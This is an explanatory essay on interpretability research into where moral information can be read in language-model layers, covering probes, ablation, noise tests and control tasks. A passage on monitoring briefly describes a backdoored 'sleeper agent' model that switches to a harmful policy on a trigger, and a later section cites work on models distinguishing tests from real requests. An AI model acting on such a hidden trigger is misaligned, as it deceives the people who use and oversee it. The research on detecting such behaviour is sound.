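# What Finding Moral Information in a Network's Layers Can and Cannot Show

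## What is being located, and what would count as finding it?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. When a user asks it whether an act is wrong, it computes the answer through billions of additions and multiplications, none of them labeled with its purpose. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those calculations do, and in 2025 and 2026 a number of its researchers studied morality. They report finding moral information at certain layers of the network, in certain neurons, or along certain directions in the space of its internal states. Well before that, neuroscientists looked for moral judgment in the brain and disagreed about what a location proves. Much of that disagreement also applies to networks, with the difference that experimenters can read, delete or replace any number in a network.

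In a small experiment reported in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion adjustable numbers and 16 layers, on 240 pairs of sentences like "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Forty pairs covered each of six areas of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty) from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about. At each layer, a simple classifier learned to sort the moral sentences from the neutral ones using only the model's internal numbers. On sentences not used to train the classifier, it was right about 95 percent of the time, averaged over all 16 layers, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy had reached that level by step 4,000 of the model's training and hardly changed over the next 32,000 steps.

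The 95 percent accuracy does not by itself show that the model has sixteen moral layers. The two sentences differ in one word, and a classifier that uses only the words, without the network, already gets 86 percent on the same kind of pair. The experimenter also recorded the model's activations as it processed the sentence without asking it for a verdict. There was therefore no moral answer for those activations to have influenced. How much the 95 percent shows depends on what the activations represent.

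### From tokens to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a long list of numbers, its embedding. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that the model holds for a token after a given layer is that token's hidden state (many papers say "residual stream"). A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It adds to it, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the whole update, minus some rescaling, in one line:

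hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the token's hidden state after layer l, aₗ is the contribution of that layer's attention heads, and fₗ is the contribution of its feed-forward block.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head compares a vector computed from the current token's hidden state with vectors computed from the earlier tokens, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". A head can match the second "Aunt" to the first and retrieve "Sally", the word that followed it. In a moral prompt, a head at the last token could similarly retrieve information from the verb at the start.

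The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function (in the original design, negative numbers become zero), and multiplies the result back down to the size of the hidden state. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated, so a neuron that responds to cruelty may also respond to something quite different.

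After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses these probabilities to express a moral verdict as a number. For a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", the number is the total probability of 14 approving words ("justified", "acceptable" and so on) minus the total probability of 14 disapproving ones. If a part of the network matters to the verdict, altering that part should change the number.

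Each layer only adds to a token's hidden state, so the hidden state at any depth equals the token's embedding plus everything the layers so far have contributed. Barez and colleagues value this property because it lets researchers attribute separate contributions to separate parts of the network. But it also keeps the embedding of "betrayed" in the sum at every later layer. Unless some layer cancels it, a classifier can detect it near the top of the stack even if no layer has done any moral processing of it. (Reblitz-Richardson's classifiers worked on the average of the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence, including the verb's.) High accuracy at layer after layer might therefore come from one word in the input, without sixteen rounds of moral processing.

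### The instruments

A *minimal pair* is two texts that differ in only one or a few words, so that an experimenter can attribute a difference in the network's response to those words. Liga and colleagues pair "Comforting a crying child at the playground" with "Mocking a crying child at the playground". The two texts in each of their pairs have the same number of tokens, so researchers can compare the network's runs on them position by position.

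A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some property from the hidden states of a finished model. Training the probe does not change the model. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. The weights also define a direction in the space of hidden states, along which the probe separates the two classes. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) describes one probe of 2,048 weights for each of six moral foundations at each layer, which gives 96 directions for a model with 16 layers.

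*Ablation* removes a part's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures what changes. The part may be a head, a neuron or a direction. If w is a direction and h a hidden state, then

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

is the hidden state with everything that pointed along w taken out.

*Activation patching* copies the activity of one part of a model from one run into another and measures how much the answer changes. Liga and colleagues run the model on the mocking version of a pair, replace one attention head's output with its output on the comforting version, let the run finish, and record the change in the verdict. They repeat this for every head.

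*Steering* adds a chosen direction, multiplied by some strength, to the hidden state to push the output one way, for instance toward approval.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild hidden states as weighted sums of a few directions from a very large learned set. Each direction is called a *feature*. Researchers hope that features will be cleaner than neurons. But the rebuilt state is an approximation, and anyone who looks only at features misses what it leaves out, which can be most of what matters. Across the 14 sparse autoencoders that Liga and colleagues tested, the median one captured about 4 percent of the difference between the hidden states of the two versions of a pair.

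### Three things called "moral"

Researchers supply the definition of morality for each of these instruments through their choice of texts and labels, and that choice usually combines several properties. Liga and colleagues point out that their medicine prompt is about a moral matter, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". Any of the three could explain why a head changes the answer.

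Moral subject matter, judgment and moral vocabulary can easily occur separately. A court report on a theft has moral subject matter but may contain no judgment. "Interrupting the speaker is rude" expresses a judgment, but by the standard of manners. "Her accent betrayed her" uses a moral word, "betrayed", without moral subject matter or judgment. A text can also be moral without using moral vocabulary. In one of the harder pairs that Reblitz-Richardson wrote, a man gives the last loaf of bread to either a "hungry" stranger or a "wealthy" one, and neither adjective is a moral word.

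The probe from the opening experiment learned to tell "moral" from "neutral", not "right" from "wrong". Even a perfect score would only show that the network distinguishes subject matter, or vocabulary, and would leave open whether anything in the network marks betrayal as bad. Different methods may also detect different senses of "moral" in the same model. Liga and colleagues conclude that the heads they located serve judgment by any norm, while the features mostly follow the word "morally".

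### Four claims

A report of "moral layers" may mean that moral information is *readable* there, so that a probe can recover it, or that the model *uses* the information. It may also mean that the parts involved are *specific* to morality or, most ambitiously, that they are *modular*. Researchers and their readers slide from one of these claims to the next, but an earlier claim is never enough to establish a later one.

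Readability is the easiest to establish, but raw accuracy is not enough, because a flexible probe can learn patterns that depend little on the model. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which a researcher trains the same probe on the same hidden states with random labels, then subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy with the real labels. Comparing the probe's accuracy with that of a words-only classifier, like the 86 percent above, guards against crediting the network with something already plain in the text.

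Suppose someone asks a model how many words there are in "She betrayed the woman". A probe would presumably still find the betrayal in the hidden states, but that information has no bearing on the answer, which would also be four if she had greeted the woman. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and they separate four properties for this reason: an internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, its format may be one that later stages can exploit, and the system may actually use it. Their example is a rat looking for food in a maze. The texture of the walls may be readable from the rat's brain and make no difference to its route, though it could matter if the rat needed to climb out. They add that even highly relevant information in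 an easily decodable format can go unused. We should expect unused information in a transformer, because its hidden states accumulate whatever earlier layers have added.

Researchers have to intervene on a network to get evidence that it uses a piece of information. Barez and colleagues distinguish *necessity*, the share of the model's performance that disappears when a researcher ablates a part, from *sufficiency*, the share that survives when the researcher replaces everything except that part. They want both compared with results for random parts of the same size, since almost any damage may disrupt a network. A null result is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. If the model's verdict doesn't change after ablation, the information may have been unused, or the network may hold a second copy. A failed linear probe is also inconclusive, because the model may use information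 in a form that no linear probe can recover.

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* adds a further condition, that part of a network represents a property only if it can get that property wrong. Suppose the hidden state indicates disloyalty in "Her accent betrayed her", where "betrayed" means "revealed", and the model's output then treats the accent as a traitor. This mistake is better evidence of how the rest of the network uses the hidden state than correct answers alone would be.

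A model can use a component to make moral judgments even if that component is not specific to morality. Suppose a model completes "She betrayed the woman, which was" with "wrong", and that one head carries information from the verb to the end of the sentence. If ablating this head removes the preference for "wrong", the model clearly uses it. But the head may do the same for "She overcooked the rice, which was", and an experiment that tested only moral sentences could not reveal this. A component is specific to morality if it matters more for moral judgments than for comparable non-moral ones, so the experiment has to test both.

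Barez and colleagues offer a score equal to the intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If morals are the target and manners, taste and logic are the controls, a head that matters equally for all four scores 0.25. With arithmetic as the only control, the same head could score close to 1, because it may have little or no effect on arithmetic. The score is therefore only as informative as the controls, and this literature has mostly used easy ones. Liga and colleagues find only one study, among the earlier work on moral components they cite, that compares moral content with another kind of norm.

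Finally, suppose that removing the head impairs the betrayal verdict twice as much as the rice verdict. The head is then specific to morality to a degree, but that does not make it a moral module. It still contributes to the rice verdict, and it may depend on earlier heads and neurons that serve both sentences. Damaging those would disrupt both verdicts.

### What a module would be

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the term "module" central to the study of the mind in 1983. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his nine marks of a module. A module handles a narrow range of inputs (domain specificity), runs automatically and fast, and delivers fairly simple outputs. Its intermediate steps are hidden from the rest of the mind. It has a fixed neural architecture, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. The ninth mark,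 which Fodor considered the most important, is informational encapsulation, meaning that the module cannot draw on information stored elsewhere while it works. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. Fodor required a module to have only most of the nine marks, to an appreciable degree.

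Two ideas that neuropsychologists attach to the list, dissociability and strong localisation, matter more for networks than the list as a whole. A system is dissociable if damage can disable it and leave the others largely intact, as in patients who lose the ability to recognise faces and little else. It is strongly localised if it sits in a limited region of circuitry that serves that system alone. Finding where a system sits doesn't show that it is strongly localised, because the same region may serve other functions.

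Some of Fodor's marks of modularity are less useful for transformers. Every part of a standard transformer runs on every token, so automatic operation can't distinguish one part from another. Encapsulation is still a meaningful criterion, but the architecture does not favour it, because each attention head and feed-forward block takes its input from a hidden state to which everything earlier has contributed. A part could learn to ignore most of that input, but researchers would have to show that it does.

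Fodor would not have expected a moral module. He thought perception and language were modular, but argued that the systems people use to decide what to believe are not, because anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant. Moral judgment seems much more like deciding what to believe than like seeing a line. Whether "She kept the money" describes a theft can depend on a will, a promise or a conversation from ten years ago. It isn't obvious why the argument would be weaker for a language model that answers the same question.

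Later writers asked for less. Peter Carruthers, who holds that the mind is modular throughout, gave up encapsulation in Fodor's sense and eventually domain specificity and strong localisation too. The evolutionary psychologists Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, treat functional specialisation as the heart of the matter. By that standard a head that favours moral sentences might already count, and the difference between a specific part and a modular one would nearly vanish. (Engineers, for their part, call every attention block a module, which only describes how they build the network.)

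For interpretability, a useful standard lies between these. A part is modular if it does a job largely by itself, is dedicated to that job, and can be damaged without damaging the others. Researchers can test each condition by ablation or patching, and none is guaranteed to hold. Barez and colleagues write that the circuits found so far, which are sets of parts that jointly produce some behaviour, are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour.

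### What depends on the difference

Someone who wants to monitor a model often needs only readable information. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger such as the year 2024 appears in its prompt and then follows a harmful policy. A single direction in its hidden states separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly. The researchers did not need to know whether the model used that direction, because a monitor only has to flag the right inputs. A monitor for moral content could work the same way, provided that the information stays readable in situations unlike those the monitor was trained on.

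Editing a model's values requires more, because the edit has to change something the model uses. That part also has to be specific to those values if the edit is to leave the model's manners, taste and reasoning intact. Barez and colleagues caution that even correctly locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate for the change.

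An audit may depend on the strongest of the four claims, that the network has a moral module. An auditor who vouches for a model's values after inspecting one region of its network is assuming that moral processing happens only there. Barez and colleagues list evaluating a model's alignment or safety from probing results as an inappropriate use of probes.

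## At which depths can moral information be read, and does the depth mean anything?

Most reports of a "moral layer" come from the same procedure. A researcher runs the model on moral and neutral texts and saves the hidden states after every layer. Each layer produces one hidden state per token, so the researcher reduces these to a single list of numbers per text by averaging over the tokens or keeping only the last token's. The researcher then trains a separate probe for each layer on most of the texts, tests it on the rest, and plots test accuracy against depth. Researchers call the layer with the highest accuracy the peak layer.

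The probe for layer l computes

pₗ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wₗ · hₗ + bₗ)))

where hₗ is the text's hidden state after layer l, wₗ is a list of weights of the same length, and bₗ is a single number. The result pₗ is the probability that the text is moral, and the probe labels the text moral when pₗ exceeds one half. Training adjusts wₗ and bₗ until the correct labels become as probable as possible. For OLMo-2 1B, each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers, while the whole dataset has only 480 sentences. A probe with that much freedom can fit almost any labeling of its training texts, which is why only accuracy on unseen texts counts.

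### A curve with no peak

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the procedure on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps during its early training. Mean accuracy over the layers rose from 59 percent before training to 73 percent after 1,000 steps, then levelled off at about 95 percent, with nearly every layer close to the ceiling.

When an accuracy curve is saturated, luck largely decides which layer scores highest. Suppose that all 16 layers have a true accuracy of exactly 95 percent and that the test set has 100 sentences. If the errors were independent across layers, the best layer would typically score about 98 percent and the worst about 91, and a plot of the scores would appear to have a peak. Real layers are tested on the same sentences and share much of their content, so their scores differ by less, but that doesn't make the highest-scoring layer any more meaningful.

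The larger OLMo-3 7B, which has 32 layers, shows the problem. Its peak was at layer 19 about halfway through the first stage of training and at layer 10 at the end of that stage. Many layers were near 100 percent by then, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that the top layer changes with the random seed of the probe, so he takes both results to mean only "mid-network". Even that may be too precise, since a random pick from a long run of tied layers will often land near the middle. (On harder sentence pairs, where accuracy stays well below the ceiling, OLMo-2 1B does have a more stable peak, at layers 8 to 10.)

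### Adding noise

Two layers can both score 95 percent even if moral and neutral sentences lie far apart at one and almost touch at the other. To tell such layers apart, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much disturbance each probe could survive. He trained the probe on clean hidden states, then added random noise to every number in the test hidden states and scored the same probe again. He did this at seven noise levels from 0.1 to 100. The *critical noise* of a layer is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 60 percent:

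σ*ₗ = min { σ : accuracy of probe l on hₗ + ε < 0.6 }

Here ε is a list of random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. He calls a layer with low critical noise "fragile".

Where accuracy had been flat, critical noise rose steeply with depth.

| Training step | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Late divided by early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
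| 4,000 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 30.0 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 44.0 | 14.7 |
| 36,000 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

From step 10,000 onward, the late layers tolerated roughly 7 to 15 times as much noise as the early ones. Most of this difference comes from the size of the hidden states, not from the model storing moral distinctions more robustly deeper in the network. The typical size of a value in a hidden state (its root mean square) grew with depth, from 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise at level 1 is therefore nearly eight times as large as a typical value in an early layer, but about the same size as one in a late layer.

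If a late layer's hidden states were exact copies of an early layer's, multiplied by eight, its probe could make the same decisions with weights one-eighth as large. The smaller weights would cut the effect of any added noise on the probe's output to one-eighth, so it would take eight times as much noise to cause the same errors. Critical noise would then be eight times higher at the late layer, even though both layers arrange the sentences identically.

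Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this by dividing each layer's hidden states by their typical size, retraining the probes and adding noise on the new scale. The ratio of late-layer to early-layer critical noise fell to about 2 (between 1.8 and 3.1 over training), and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints critical noise no longer increased steadily from early to middle to late layers. Rescaling also removed an apparent decline over training. Average critical noise had fallen from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but after rescaling it went from 13.8 to 15.0. He does not treat the remaining factor of 2 as real, because rescaling equalises the size of the hidden states but not their shape, and the same noise can do more harm where they vary along only a few directions.

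Hidden states grow because layers add to them. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1. The expected squared length of the sum is then L, so its length is about √L. For sixteen layers, that would be about 4, compared with 16 if all the vectors pointed the same way. The eightfold growth in OLMo-2 1B is between these values, though real layers also differ in how much they add.

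The growth has little direct effect on what the model computes next. In most current models, each block rescales the hidden state before using it, so the block's output depends far more on the hidden state's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains. Noise relative to the signal is therefore the better measure for comparing layers.

An older method had the same problem. Researchers used to train a single probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers and assume that the information was in the layers with the largest weights. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed why this can fail for XLNet, a language model whose embeddings are much smaller in magnitude than its later hidden states. A large weight on the embeddings may only compensate for their size. Fayyaz and colleagues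 therefore doubted an earlier conclusion that XLNet relies heavily on its embeddings to work out which expressions refer to the same thing.

Noise is safer for comparing different models at the same layer. Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of OLMo-2 1B further, one on fables and folk tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin. Peak probe accuracy was 74 or 75 percent in all three, but average critical noise was lowest after the repeated statements (5.6, against 7.4 for the tales and 6.9 for Darwin). In a finer reanalysis, rescaling to correct for size removed about two-thirds of this gap, and the remainder was only just distinguishable from zero.

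### Layer 63 and layer 17

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, report peaks at very different depths in two much larger models. They had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about moral scenarios in four written steps. Another language model divided 100 points for each step among five ethical frameworks, including Kantian duty and utilitarianism. They then trained a linear probe at each of 81 layers to predict that division from the hidden state of the step's last token. They scored the probes by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a predicted division is from the actual one and is zero for a perfect prediction.

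The best probe for Llama was at layer 63, 78 percent of the way through the network, with a divergence of 0.123. The best for Qwen was at layer 17, 21 percent of the way through, with 0.137. Both beat a baseline that uses only the step's position among the four (0.159 and 0.165). Huang and colleagues suggest that differences in alignment training or training data may explain the different depths. On their reading, Llama encodes the framework near the output after extensive processing, while Qwen establishes it early and refines it later. This is possible, but it would be easy to come up with a similar explanation for a peak at any depth.

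It isn't clear that there are two distinct peaks to explain. In Llama, 26 of the 81 layers came within 0.005 of the best score, and layer 50 scored 0.1241 against 0.1234 for layer 63. In Qwen, 14 layers were that close to the best. More seriously, 23 of Qwen's late probes failed to train properly. From layer 57 onward their divergences rose above 1, reaching 11.77 at layer 78. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unstable optimisation and rightly draw no conclusions from those layers. But the failures fall in the part of the network where Llama does best. Layer 17 is therefore the best of the Qwen layers with a working probe, and a better one could lie deeper. (Large hidden states are one possible cause, since a learning rate that suits small inputs can be unstable on large ones. Rescaling each layer before training would test this.)

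In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the best layer for a truth probe lies at 64 to 80 percent of the depth in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, or roughly layers 52 to 65 on an 81-layer scale. Truth and ethical framework could peak at different depths, so this does not show that Qwen's moral peak is in those layers. But it does make a comparison that leaves them out hard to rely on.

Huang and colleagues also applied each model's probes to the other model. The best transferred probes had a divergence of 0.182 in both directions, worse than the baseline that uses only the step. They conclude that model-specific components dominate the encoding. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A direct transfer would probably fail even if both models organised ethical frameworks in the same way, because the 500th number in a hidden state, for example, need not mean the same thing in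 two separately trained networks.

Depth also varies across models in a study that used a different measure. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used the hidden state of the last token to compute directions that separate violations of each moral foundation from violations of ordinary social norms. At every fourth layer, they then measured how closely the ten best-matching sparse autoencoder features aligned with each direction. Alignment peaked around layers 15 to 19 in two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. It was high in both early and late layers in Qwen2.5-7B, and peaked in the final layers in Qwen3-30B. Part of this variation may come from the autoencoders, because each layer has its own, and a layer could score higher only because its autoencoder learned better-matching features.

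Linguistic information also sits at different depths in different models. Fayyaz and colleagues probed BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA for information such as which phrases are names and who did what to whom. This information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. They suggest that the training objectives explain the difference. BERT and XLNet are trained to recover missing words, so their last layers may lose some contextual information in order to produce an exact word. ELECTRA is trained to detect which words have been replaced, and context remains useful for that through the last layer.

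To summarise a whole curve instead of picking its top, they used a centre of gravity:

centre = Σ l·cₗ / Σ cₗ

where cₗ is the score of layer l. One lucky layer hardly moves this average, so it is more stable than a peak. It does not solve the problem of saturation, though. If all 16 layers of a model score the same, their centre of gravity is 8.5, and a careless reader could report that moral information is concentrated in the middle of the network.

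So "layer 63 is a moral layer" can only mean that, among the probes Huang and colleagues trained on the last tokens of Llama's reasoning steps, the one at layer 63 predicted the framework labels best, by a very small margin. This could be useful to someone building a monitor for the same model, but it gives no reason to look at layer 63, or at 78 percent of the depth, in another model.

### Which token the probe reads

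The choice between averaging over tokens and using the last token can by itself change the layer at which a probe's accuracy peaks. "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" differ only in the verb. The average includes the verb, whose embedding differs between the sentences even before the first layer. The last token is the same in both, so a probe on it can do no better than chance until an attention head has brought it information from the verb. The same computation in the same model could therefore produce an early peak with averaging and a later one with the last token.

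Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, measured this effect across 25 models and 13 datasets, none about morality. Most of the models were much smaller than today's chatbots. The best layer fell in the first third of the network in 61 percent of runs that used averaging. It fell in the last third in 67 percent of runs that used the hidden state of a special token, which many models use to represent the whole text.

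Those two figures mix different tasks, because Batra and colleagues used averaging only for classifying single texts. A fairer comparison includes only their classification runs, where the best layer was in the first third of the network in 88 of 144 runs with averaging (61 percent) and 33 of 143 with a single token (23 percent). The mix of models differs somewhat between the two groups, but the gap is large. In models trained to produce sentence embeddings, the median peak was at 8 percent of the depth with averaging and 83 percent with the last token.

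Batra and colleagues also distinguish the exact best layer from the first layer that comes within 0.01 of it. For models that generate text from left to right, on multiple-choice questions, the exact best layer was in the first third of the network only 46 percent of the time. But in every such group, some layer in the first third came within 0.01 of the best. Whether a report calls this information "early" or "late" therefore depends on which of the two layers its writer uses.

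These differences matter for the moral studies because those studies use different readouts. Reblitz-Richardson averaged over all tokens, while Huang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used the last one. The best readout also changed with the amount of data in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, where the last token worked best with 100 labeled examples but a learned weighting of several final tokens did better with 10,000. Anyone comparing the depths from two studies should first run both readouts on the same models, with the same texts and labels.

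### Written, readable, needed

Even a peak that stayed at the same layer under all these changes would not show where the model computes or uses moral information. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so what one layer writes can remain readable many layers later. A toy model with six layers illustrates the problem, using only the first number in the verb's hidden state. Layer 1 adds a value u that is unrelated to morality and spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5 across sentences. Layer 3 adds 1 if the verb is moral and −1 if it is neutral.

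| Layer | What happens | First number afterwards | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The layer adds u | u | 50% |
| 2 | No change | u | 50% |
| 3 | The layer adds 1 or −1 | u + 1 or u − 1 | 83% |
| 4 | A head copies the number to the last token | u + 1 or u − 1 | 83% |
| 5 | The layer subtracts u | 1 or −1 | 100% |
| 6 | No change | 1 or −1 | 100% |

The 83 percent comes from a probe that labels the verb moral when the number is above zero. It mislabels a moral verb only when u is below −1, which happens one time in six, and it mislabels neutral verbs equally often. At layer 5, a head brings the value of u from another token and the layer subtracts it, which removes these errors. Accuracy therefore peaks at layer 5, although layer 3 made the moral distinction. The model uses that distinction at layer 4, and after that the verb's hidden state could lose it without changing the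 answer. Probes at layers 5 and 6 would still be perfect even though the model no longer needs the information they read.

In a real network, a later layer can also cancel or transform what an earlier one wrote, so information does not have to persist. A technical note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, warns against reading too much into the addition. Each later contribution depends nonlinearly on the hidden state it starts from, so a change at one layer can have quite different effects further on. Still, persistence seems common in large models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the second half change the hidden state much less than earlier ones, except for the last few. Neighbouring layers then hold nearly the same hidden state, which may be why so many of the Llama probes in Huang and colleagues' study were almost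 tied.

The depth at which information is first readable depends on the accuracy threshold the researcher chooses. Reblitz-Richardson counts a layer as readable at 60 percent accuracy or above, far below the words-only classifier's 86 percent. The verb's embedding alone is probably enough to reach 60 percent, so "first readable" means little more than "present in the input". Reporting the first layer whose accuracy is clearly higher than the words-only classifier's would be more informative.

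The most readable layer is a sensible choice for a monitor. With 100,000 labels, the truth probes in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* had an error 0.018 to 0.085 lower at the best layer than at the last. Information can be most readable well before the output because the last layers have to produce the next word. For example, Liga and colleagues estimated which standard of judgment, such as morality or manners, was most prominent inside Llama and Qwen models. Their estimate matched the human annotators' choice for 77 to 89 percent of pairs at the best layer, but for only 31 to 67 percent at the output.

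Researchers can use activation patching to find the last layer at which information is needed. They replace the verb's hidden state in "She betrayed the woman" with the one from "She greeted the woman" after layer 1, then after layer 2 in a fresh run, and so on. A swap after layer 3 changes the toy model's answer, but a swap after layer 4 has no effect because the last token already has its own copy of the information. A researcher who used the probe curve to choose where to intervene would try layer 5 or 6, find no effect, and might wrongly conclude that the model never used the information.

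## Does the probe read moral content or the words that go with it?

A curve of probe accuracy over depth is evidence about morality only if the probes respond to morality, which they may not. Training pushes a probe to use any difference between the texts labeled "moral" and the rest. It can separate them by vocabulary if "betrayed" and "robbed" occur only in the moral texts, by topic if the moral texts are about crime and the neutral ones about cooking, or by template if each group ends with its own question. A flexible probe may also memorise which words had which label.

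### What random labels can catch

The control task that Barez and colleagues recommend comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right in new sentences only by identifying the word and recalling its label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

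Suppose a moral dataset uses 100 verbs, half of them moral, with several sentences for each. For the control task, the experimenter tosses a coin for each verb and gives all its sentences the label 1 for heads or 0 for tails. "Betrayed" and "greeted" might get 1, and "robbed" 0. A linear probe scores 95 percent on the real labels and 65 percent on the coin-toss labels, and the difference, 30 points, is its selectivity. A probe with an extra layer of neurons scores 96 and 92 percent, a selectivity of 4 points. The second probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have learned almost any labeling of the verbs, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about how the model arranges the moral ones.

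Hewitt and Liang found this kind of contrast when they probed for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model with two main layers.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| With a hidden layer | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer | 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Probes for parts of speech are more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but they are more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 is closer to the word embeddings, so a probe there can identify words more easily and rely on them more. If a moral probe's accuracy peaks in an early layer, the cause could be the same.

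Some researchers shuffle the labels across individual examples instead of assigning them by word. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), accuracy on a three-way task fell from between 0.69 and 0.91 with the real labels to 0.332 after such a shuffle. No probe, however flexible, can beat chance on new examples after training on labels unrelated to the inputs. The shuffle can therefore expose a leak between training and test data, but not how much the probe can memorise, which assigning labels by word was meant to measure.

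Selectivity can also be too strict a test. It treats success on random labels as the probe's own learning, but hidden states help the probe learn those labels because they identify words very well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a learned prompt in place of a separate classifier. That probe scored 74 percent on random part-of-speech labels and would have counted as the least selective in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative throughout training for two properties of sentence structure, because word identity was easier to read than structure. A moral property that depends on how words combine could get a negative score for the same reason, even if the model represents it.

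For morality, the bigger problem is that moral labels correlate with particular words. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so nasty verbs probably lie close together, and a linear probe can separate them from other verbs far more easily than it can learn a random split. A probe that had learned only to recognize nasty verbs would therefore easily pass the control task.

### Matching the control to the shortcut

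Later work often designs a control to test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from earlier positions in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and label but removed any other. All 50 probes in the main comparison still outperformed this control. A similar control for a moral probe would shuffle labels among sentences with the same verb, provided the dataset uses each verb under both labels.

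Another option is to keep the test words out of the training set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that this makes control tasks unnecessary for a probe that counts characters, since the probe can't have memorised the answer for a word it wasn't trained on. This works less well for morality, because the training set can still contain words similar to the test words. For example, a probe might be trained on "betrayed" and tested on "deceived".

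Templates need a different remedy, which is to train the probe on every combination of format and purpose. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell test questions from ordinary user requests. The test questions came from standard benchmarks with rigid formats, such as multiple choice. When another language model rewrote user requests in those formats, the probe classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without the format had almost no effect. When the training data contained all four combinations of format and purpose, the error on the reformatted requests fell to 7.2 percent. Some of that improvement may come from other differences between the sources, because the test questions and user requests were taken from separate collections.

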